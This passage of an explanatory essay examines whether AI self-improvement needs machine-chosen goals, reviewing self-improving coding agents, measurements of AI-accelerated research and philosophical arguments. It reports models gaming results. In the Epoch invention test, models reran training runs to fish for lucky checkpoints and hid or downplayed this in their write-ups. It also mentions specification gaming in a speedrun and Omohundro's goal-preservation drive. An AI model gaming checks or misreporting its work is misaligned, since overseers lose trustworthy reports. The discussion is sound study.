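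In one comparison, the original agent did all the editing and progress tapered off quickly, so the improved agents were better at improving agents. This is modest but direct evidence for the kind of cycle Yudkowsky describes. In another, there was no archive and each agent edited the latest version, and progress was also worse. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only the current leader would have discarded them.

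The Darwin Gödel Machine made all of these changes in its scaffold, though. The language models stayed as Anthropic and OpenAI had trained them. Zhang and colleagues say agents could in principle rewrite their own training programs, but they left this out because training takes so much computing. The rule for picking parent agents was also fixed. By Yampolskiy's strict standard, the system improves itself well but never replaces the most important part of its design.

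### Successors in 2026

Later systems changed how the search chooses which agents to build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a potential parent by how well all its descendants have done, because an agent with a mediocre score may still have excellent descendants. The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this method and gives agents more evidence to learn from. An agent can compare its failures on several tasks, which helps separate real weaknesses from chance failures. It can also study how an agent from another branch handled the same task. ELITE, a system by Ren and co-authors, does not use benchmark scores during the search.

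| System | What guides the search | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Each agent's score | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Scores of an agent's descendants | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The same, plus comparisons across tasks and branches | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| ELITE | A model's inspection of the code | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 85.6% |

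The Huxley and Mendel rows come from a single comparison with the same starting agent and budget. Mendel's lead there is three tasks out of 60, and Liu and colleagues made few repeat runs. Mendel's lead on Polyglot is more convincing. Both systems started at 50.8%, and Mendel reached 93.2% while Huxley reached 77.9%.

The other rows are not comparable, mainly because the language models differ. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives 56.7% as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's original result on the same kind of 60-task test. In Liu's comparison, the starting agent scored 68.3% before it had edited anything, presumably because it used a newer model. That advance came from outside the self-improvement loop, and it put the new agent ahead of where the earlier loop finished.

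The scaffold still matters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 45.0% to 75.0% when Liu and his co-authors gave it the scaffold that Mendel had developed with a different model. A better model and a better scaffold both help, but these systems can produce only the scaffold for themselves.

ELITE is the most surprising of the successors because no agent attempts a benchmark task until the search is over. In each generation, a model reads the agent's current code, proposes several improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent. It then inspects the resulting programs, selects mechanisms that should work well together, and combines them in one descendant. Automatic checks confirm that the descendant runs and can use its tools. On the same 60 tasks, ELITE scored 85.6%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7% and Huxley 88.3%. Ren and colleagues report that ELITE's search took about a ninth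 as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine's and a third as long as Huxley's.

A coding agent can make large improvements to itself without a score to guide it, at least when its model can already judge well what makes a coding agent work. The model acquired that judgement in training, and ELITE doesn't change the model. It is unclear how much more the method could improve the agent once the model ran out of good ideas.

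Another limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that a fixed procedure turns the records of past attempts into an instruction for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. Agents first improved themselves at predicting which research papers would be accepted and at designing rewards for robots. The researchers then froze the improvement procedures these agents had developed and applied them to an unfamiliar task, marking solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. After 50 rounds, the best new agents typically reached 63% accuracy. With the original procedure, the typical score after the same number of rounds was zero.

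This is the best evidence so far that a program can improve its general ability to improve programs. But the zero is partly misleading, because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format. In a longer experiment, agents could keep editing the procedure for 200 rounds. Those that began with an improved procedure reached 64% and those that began from scratch reached 61%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The learned procedure saved time, but it may not have raised the score that agents could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

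### People still supply the measure of success

The Gödel machine needs a utility function from its designers, and the Darwin Gödel Machine needs a benchmark. ELITE needs no benchmark during the search, but people told it to build a better coding agent and chose the tests that showed it had. Another successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, develops a reviewer along with the coding agent, but according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the reviewer only supplies an extra signal before the full Polyglot test.

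Within these limits, the agents choose their own subgoals. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent, for example, decides which of its weaknesses to work on next, and nobody tells it to write a better editing tool. People set the overall goal, which is to become better at a certain kind of programming.

In these systems, people choose the goal once and the machine carries on for many rounds, a possibility that the two-part claim leaves out. But one goal may not be enough, since a system that scores 93% on Polyglot has little room to improve there. People could set a more open-ended goal, such as "get better at AI research", but then the system would have to work out for itself what counts as better.

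### Limits on self-improving software

Yampolskiy collects many reasons why recursive self-improvement might stall or be impossible. Some are true but far off, such as the physical limits on computer speed. Others apply only to particular tasks. For example, a program that already plays checkers perfectly can't play better by becoming more intelligent.

He also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program that cannot solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. This proves very little, because a program that rewrites itself to solve a problem in a day instead of a thousand years has improved in the way that matters for an explosion, even if it could eventually have solved the problem without the rewrite. The proof also leaves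 out anything the program learns from new data or experiments.

A more serious worry is that a system might be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. Greater intelligence might not help, because a more intelligent system could also be harder to understand. Today's agents have this problem, since they can read their scaffolds but make little sense of their parameters. However, the people who train language models don't understand the parameters either, and they still produce better models. A machine could presumably do the same by running experiments, though it would need enough computing power to run them.

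Errors could also build up. A small fault that does no immediate harm may survive into later versions and combine with other faults until the system breaks or misjudges its successors. ELITE's performance did collapse when Ren and his co-authors removed the automatic checks. But the checks are simple, and a system with an archive can go back to an earlier version. Good engineering seems able to control faults that a test can detect, though faults in the tests themselves are much harder to deal with.

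Yampolskiy cites another obstacle from Chalmers, which is that the abilities people care about may not be correlated with the ability to design better software. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this because its agents practise programming and use the same skill to edit themselves. When Zhang, Zhao and their co-authors applied the original version to paper review and robotics, its typical score on both was zero. It did far better after they adapted its instructions by hand. *Hyperagents* reduces the need for such adaptation, but programming still seems to be a special case because practising it also trains the skill needed for self-improvement.

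### Hall's objection

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall doubted that programming was a promising route to runaway self-improvement. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, an essay from February 2009, he observed that whenever programmers discover a better technique, somebody soon builds it into a tool that all programmers can use. If automatic programming were easy for AI, he argued, even narrow AI would already have produced assistants that made human programmers drastically more productive. He saw steady progress but no such leap, and concluded that automatic programming couldn't be easy.

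This was a good argument in 2009. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), Hall had described automatic programming as one of AI's most poorly developed subfields and predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He cited the computer scientist Lou Steinberg's explanation that if a description of a program is much simpler than the program itself, understanding it takes general knowledge of the world. The sceptic on LessWrong who imagined a superb programmer with no idea what code to write had much the same worry.

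The assistants that Hall said were missing now exist, so his conclusion about automatic programming no longer follows. Even if Anthropic's engineers overestimated their fourfold gain, a system that writes most of a company's code is a drastic change. Hall's prediction about which jobs would be automated first also looks wrong. Programming may have been easier to automate than he expected because there is so much existing code to learn from and a computer can quickly check whether a program runs.

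But the new tools don't prove the opposite of what Hall believed. He argued that easy automatic programming would lead to powerful assistants, but it doesn't follow that powerful assistants will lead to an explosion. They may only speed up programming until some other part of research limits overall progress.

The tools also aren't narrow AI in Hall's sense, because they run on language models that learned from an enormous range of human writing and can use that knowledge to interpret a loosely worded request. This fits another of Hall's claims, that large-scale programming draws on the full range of cognitive abilities. He inferred that automatic programming would arrive no sooner than general competence. General competence and programming ability seem to have improved together, much earlier than he expected.

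Hall wrote that the hardest part of programming is working out the concepts on which a system will rest, and his point still holds. Major improvements to a program are difficult if the new version has to do exactly what the old one did. Most real improvements make the program do something different that is at least as good. The self-improving agents of 2025 and 2026 mostly worked on the easier kind of problem, in which the aim stayed the same and only the means changed. Someone who invents a new kind of AI system has to decide what the system should do as well as how to build it.

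Hall's economic argument needs more correction. He assumed that 30,000 researchers were improving AI at the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend of computer chips doubling in capacity every year or two. On that assumption, each researcher would contribute about 0.002% a year, and a single human-level AI would contribute no more. The AI would therefore do better to work as an accountant and buy new hardware with its salary.

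This may be true of one AI working alone, but software is easy to copy. Hall also considers 30,000 researchers who build AIs that can do their jobs, resign, and spend their salaries on running copies of those AIs. He calculates that the workforce would more than triple every year, reaching the equivalent of about 5 billion people in ten years, which he calls an upper limit. However, if each researcher added 0.002% a year, 5 billion of them would improve AI about 100,000-fold in a single year. To keep growth steady, Hall has to assume that returns fall about as fast as the workforce grows. They might, but whether they do is the central question about an explosion, and Hall assumes the answer.

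Hall didn't think unlimited self-improvement was impossible, because the scientific community has gone on learning for centuries with no obvious limit. Many people called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy" because researchers had tried for decades to build programs that kept learning, and the programs kept stalling. Hall thought an explosion would need a community of AIs as able as research scientists, since a lone thinker can get stuck in one way of seeing a problem while a community tries many. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive gives this view a little support, since agents made more progress when they could return to ideas that had looked unpromising. But the agents in the archive all used the same underlying models and pursued the same benchmark, whereas scientists also disagree about which problems are worth solving.

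## How well do current systems solve problems that people set?

The self-improving agents of 2025 and 2026 worked mostly on programming tests. Inside AI companies, similar models do much more varied work, from repairing crashed training runs to designing experiments, and several organisations have published figures on how well they do it. A person sets the goal in nearly all of this work, so the figures are evidence about the first half of the claim, the ability to solve problems.

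### Writing code

Before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code that the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only code that went into production, and is probably a slight underestimate because the company cannot trace all of Claude's contributions and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

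The amount of code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

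When code takes less work to write, people also take on different tasks. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the company presumably valued the fixes at less than four years of an engineer's time.

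The true gain may be between two and four times. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The fourfold figure is the median answer from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that one could learn little from it about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

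Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Outside evidence is less favourable, at least for models from early 2026. METR found that maintainers of public software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the SWE-bench benchmark's tests. A change can fix a bug and still be hard for other people to understand or build on.

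Claude also reviews code now, which somewhat reduces the load on human reviewers, who had become a bottleneck. Anthropic calculated that an automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website.

### Longer tasks

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, up from about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would be tenfold growth each year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

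The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and rewards strengthen whatever worked. This method is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

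Figures from real research work are much lower. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents were by then running for 3.1 working days for every day its research staff worked. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents completed successfully.

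OpenAI's follow-up report in November estimated how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models probably explain some of the increase, but OpenAI's researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate.

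By October, OpenAI's agents were finishing slightly under half of the tasks that take two to four hours, while METR estimated from its tests that the best public models could finish about half of the tasks that take 27 hours. The two organisations define success differently and may not have covered the same models, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference between the tasks. A good test task comes with everything a model needs and a clear way to check the answer, whereas a task inside a company may depend on other people's unfinished code or on something a colleague knows that nobody has written down.

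Anthropic reports a much higher success rate on its most open-ended tasks, 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days. But another Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes, and Anthropic did not grade difficulty by the time a person would need, so its percentage is hard to compare with OpenAI's.

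The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee.

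Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Cunningham and his fellow economists expected AI to help most with making finished models run faster, because checking such work takes few resources. Quick checking may matter less than they thought, or OpenAI's staff may give agents especially hard problems in this area.

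### Experiments with a clear score

Models do much better when they can measure their own progress. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

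The size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves. Engineers have already worked hard on the code that trains large models, so this result doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast. Comparing Claude with earlier models and with people is more informative. On this kind of problem, Claude went from slightly worse than a skilled person to far better in less than a year.

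In a pilot experiment on a similar problem, METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). They had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the better model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but the pilot covered only one task, and the speed of a program is one of the easiest things in AI research to measure.

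In a less routine project, Anthropic had Claude agents design all the experiments on an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measures how much of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would close half of the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the actual gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing.

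The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers. This hardly weakens the result, since a company can buy more agent time far more easily than it can find more researchers. A more serious problem is that the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. The agents found methods that scored extremely well on the rubric people had given them, but the rubric was only a stand-in for the problem Anthropic wanted to solve.

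### How much faster has AI research become?

Machines can do many AI research tasks quickly without speeding up research overall very much, because bottlenecks remain. For example, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI points out that its computing supply had also grown a lot.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

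The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
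| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | around 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

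The estimate also depends on models the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it. This is the least certain step, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without Claude. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

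A separate measure suggests that a large effect is at least possible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which The Rundown AI summarises, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings. If machines did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. But Claude also helps with much of the work that people lead, so the total effect could well be larger.

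Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to withhold information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about it.

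Anthropic's own statements give a similar picture. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

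AI is probably already making AI research substantially faster while people still set the direction. A doubling of speed doesn't show whether an explosion will follow, because growth models with and without an explosion look much the same at this stage. The index also measures improvement on well-specified tasks, which models do best, and progress on vaguer tasks may have been slower.

### Inventing new methods

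Much of AI's research work applies methods that people already know. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a new method. The test used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to have seen it in training.

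Epoch AI asked each of the two models to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training, that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared any improvement with SDPO's. Each model had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments, analyse the results and decide when to stop. It had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI training, and no internet access.

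Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. When Epoch compared the techniques after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that broke the terms of the task, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's share was 2%, effectively no improvement, according to Owen's full report (2026).

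Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance differences between them. If a useless method runs ten times, the best result will probably look like an improvement. Their reasoning records show that both models recognised this and did it anyway. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out, so the researchers had to check everything themselves.

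Even when the models knew of an idea, they had trouble turning it into a working method. Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

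One test of one technique cannot settle how inventive models are. The comparison is also demanding, because SDPO is a published success and most ideas that human researchers try don't work well enough to be published. A good researcher with the same 3,000 hours of chip time might well have failed to match SDPO. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

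Current systems also sometimes invent methods that work. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes an attempt to beat the speed record for training a program to recognise small images from a standard collection. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 could not improve on the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable found a new way of shrinking the images and cut the time to 1.828 seconds. The improvement was real but modest, at about 8%, and people had to do a lot of regrading to separate it from apparent gains that exploited gaps in the rules.

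The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the company asked about, but said that its coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is accurate, models are beginning to contribute to the methods used for the largest systems. It is hard to tell how much, because "helped" could mean anything from proposing an idea to running the experiment that confirmed it.

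Models have also produced new results in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of them from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. AI still cannot match an ordinary advance in training methods, probably in large part because ideas there are harder to test. A mathematician or a model can test a step in a proof by reasoning about it, and a proof checker can confirm a formal version without any new experiment. Mistakes still get through, and the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In research on training methods, an idea may need many hours of computing before it produces any result, and chance variation can then make a bad idea look good.

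AI research shows the same difference. Models now do most of the coding at Anthropic and beat skilled people at improving a program against a quick, reliable score. They are much less dependable on real research tasks that take several hours, and they have not yet shown that they can independently invent a training method as good as a recent human one. So if self-improvement stalled today, the cause could be a poor choice of problems, but it could also be that the models failed to solve problems that people had chosen well.

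## Must the machine have final goals of its own?

On the strictest reading of the two-part claim, a machine could start an intelligence explosion only if it adopted final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, that nobody gave it. This requirement alone would rule out the coding agents at Anthropic and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, however good they became at their work, because they all pursue goals that people gave them. Few writers state the requirement this bluntly, but several have defended something close to it.

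### Would a machine lose interest in improving itself?

Most accounts of an intelligence explosion assume that each machine will be motivated to build the next one. Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist at MIT, questioned this in *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), arguing that the feedback loop "might quickly sputter out" unless motivation keeps up with intelligence. One of his examples is Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who has an enormous intellect but no big goal and spends most of his time complaining. Another is a machine that calculates that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decides that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and plays video games for the rest of its existence.

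Boyden points out that repeating a process doesn't always lead to growth. If you type a number into a calculator and keep pressing the cosine key (with angles in radians), the display settles at about 0.739 and stays there. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Boyden thinks a society could also reach a fixed point, in which everybody watches videos forever.

Weak motivation could stop an explosion even if the machines were always able to build better successors. Suppose each machine could build a successor twice as able as itself by working on it full time. If every generation did so, the tenth successor would be 1,024 times as able as the original. But if each generation put in half as much effort as the one before, and got half the percentage gain, ability would be multiplied by 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, and so on, and would never reach five times its starting level.

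Marvin's gloom is a human trait, though. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns against expecting machines to have human-like drives. A machine built to calculate the digits of pi need not be discouraged by the death of the sun. Boyden's other worries don't depend on human emotions. A more intelligent machine can think of more things to do, and some of them may distract it from building a successor. Something that imitates the satisfaction it is looking for could also take over its motivation, as happens in addiction.

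Boyden's remedy is for engineers to build in motivation, along with a desire to pass it on to the next generation. If he is right, an explosion needs a lasting goal, but people can supply it. The machine that takes up video games has adopted a goal nobody gave it, so in that example the freedom to choose final goals ends the explosion.

### Landgrebe and Smith on machine will

Boyden assumes that engineers could give a machine motivation. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that a machine could have a will at all. According to University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), they argue that every AI application rests on human intentions, even if the intention is to produce random outputs, so there cannot be a machine will. They conclude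 that AI will never become uncontrollable and irreversible, which is what they mean by a singularity.

The book's main argument is different:

1. An AI as intelligent as people would have to be a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system.
2. To build the emulation, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves.
3. The brain is a complex system, and it is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
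4. So no AI can be as intelligent as people.
5. A singularity would require a machine that can engineer a more intelligent one. At first it would also have to persuade people to help, and only an AI as intelligent as people could do all this.
6. So there will be no singularity.

None of these steps involves a will, so the argument's success doesn't depend on whether machines have one. Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, and their second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. The computer scientist William Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they have shown only that human-level AI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques.

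Another reason the first step looks weak is that today's models match or beat skilled people at many programming tasks, although Landgrebe and Smith wrote that no machine could ever match the general cognitive performance of a crow. Nobody had to emulate a brain to build these models. Programming is only a small part of what people can do, but an explosion needs machines that are good at AI research, and it isn't obvious that they must also be good at everything else. The fifth step is doubtful too, because AI companies already provide chips, electricity and staff without any machine having to persuade them.

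The separate argument about will doesn't work either. Even if every goal a machine pursues goes back to some person's intention, it doesn't follow that people have to keep forming intentions for the process to continue. A forest fire can spread without any further intentions from the arsonist who started it. Likewise, the people who built the Darwin Gödel Machine didn't have to plan each change that its agents made.

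The computer scientist Robin K. Hill notes in *Whence Machine Volition?* that when people worry about AI "going rogue", they may mean that it will turn against humanity, or only that it will do something harmful that its programmers didn't anticipate. The second doesn't require the machine to have a will, and an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could be of that kind.

In the University of Zurich's *AI and Intelligence*, the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock says he thinks people could in principle build AI systems that set themselves goals, though he asks whether we would want to. He says that all cognitive abilities need some material vehicle, but that it makes basically no difference which material it is. If an intelligence explosion doesn't require a will, it could happen even if Landgrebe and Smith are right and machines can't have goals of their own.

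### Open-ended intelligence

A better argument for the requirement is that a fixed goal might limit how intelligent a machine can become. Intelligence is commonly defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, researchers at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, object to this definition because whoever sets a goal has already defined a problem. They think general intelligence starts earlier, "in the formation or identification of the problems to be solved".

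We might try to avoid the limit by giving the machine a universal goal that includes all the others. Weinbaum and Veitas think this is absurd, because any action that served some goals would work against others. An agent needs a definite perspective before it can act intelligently. They argue that this perspective can form gradually, without a single moment of choice. For example, two agents might meet without knowing each other's goals, and both might form their goals as they interact.

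In *Superintelligence* (2015), an essay on the work of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes an open-ended intelligence as one that pursues goals but also revises them, creates new ones, and may suddenly give up a goal it has had for a long time. He compares this to the way children become interested in fundamentally different things as they grow, rather than just getting better at achieving what they wanted as babies. He concludes that a machine built to maximise its original goals, no matter what, would never develop in this sense.

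Goertzel also thinks such a machine would lose to its competitors. Suppose one AI can build any successor it can imagine, while a rival can build only successors that share the rival's goals. The first AI has more designs to choose from, so he expects it to win a struggle for power.

But the extra freedom helps only if the best design has different goals. If the same design would work equally well with the old goals, the rival's only disadvantage is that it has to make sure the goals survive each change. That might take a lot of work, so Goertzel could still be right about who would win. However, he describes the winners as "simply concerned with creating the most powerful successor systems", and this concern is itself a goal that stays the same from one generation to the next. If it could change too, some of their descendants might stop trying to build more powerful successors.

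Goertzel is mostly predicting what machines much more intelligent than people will do. He expects them to leave their original goals behind, but he also suggests that explicit goals could be useful scaffolding early on. His own AI project, OpenCog, has goals that its programmers wrote. An explosion could therefore start with goals that people supplied, even if Goertzel is right that the machines would later abandon them.

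### What if people supply the goal?

In 1998, a contributor to a futurist mailing list objected to the requirement that the machine have final goals of its own. The contributor argued that different researchers will give their AIs different goals, and at least one will probably choose "enhance your intelligence", because that is what the researcher was already trying to do. The contributor thought this would be enough to start a singularity if plenty of computers were available and the AI could become more intelligent by using more of them.

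The last condition is demanding, since more computing power may bring diminishing returns. But an AI that couldn't turn computing power into intelligence would be stuck whether it was given its goal or chose it itself.

People might not even have to mention intelligence. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced systems will tend to improve themselves whatever their goals are, unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, illustrated this in a 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), with a robot that cares only about chess:

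1. The robot takes whatever actions best serve its goal.
2. One possible action is to change its own software, and a better algorithm would help it in every later game.
3. So it has a reason to improve itself, although nobody told it to.
4. If a change altered its goal, the robot would stop trying to win at chess, which would be a terrible result by its present goal.
5. So it also has a reason to keep its goal the same while it changes everything else.

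Suppose the robot has time for 1,000 games and wins half of them. If it gives up 100 games to work on its own code and then wins 70% of the rest, it will win 630 games instead of 500, so improving itself is worthwhile. But if it had time for only 200 games, the same work would leave it with 70 wins instead of 100.

The fifth step is an informal version of the Gödel machine's rule for changing its utility function. Omohundro allows three exceptions. A system's utility function might reward it for changing that function. The system might delete a part of the function that takes up a lot of storage and that it never expects to use. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge, and let others see this, to deter them from attacking it.

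Omohundro also considers something like the hijacking that Boyden feared. If the robot's goal is to increase the number in an internal register that counts its wins, it can do this without playing chess. If its goal is to win actual games, changing the register doesn't help. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because people usually have to train a system using some kind of measurement.

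If Omohundro is right, an ordinary goal set by people could give the machine the motivation Boyden wanted, and the machine would try to preserve that goal through each round of improvement. It would then not need final goals of its own, and a tendency to change its final goals could even hinder its improvement.

### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

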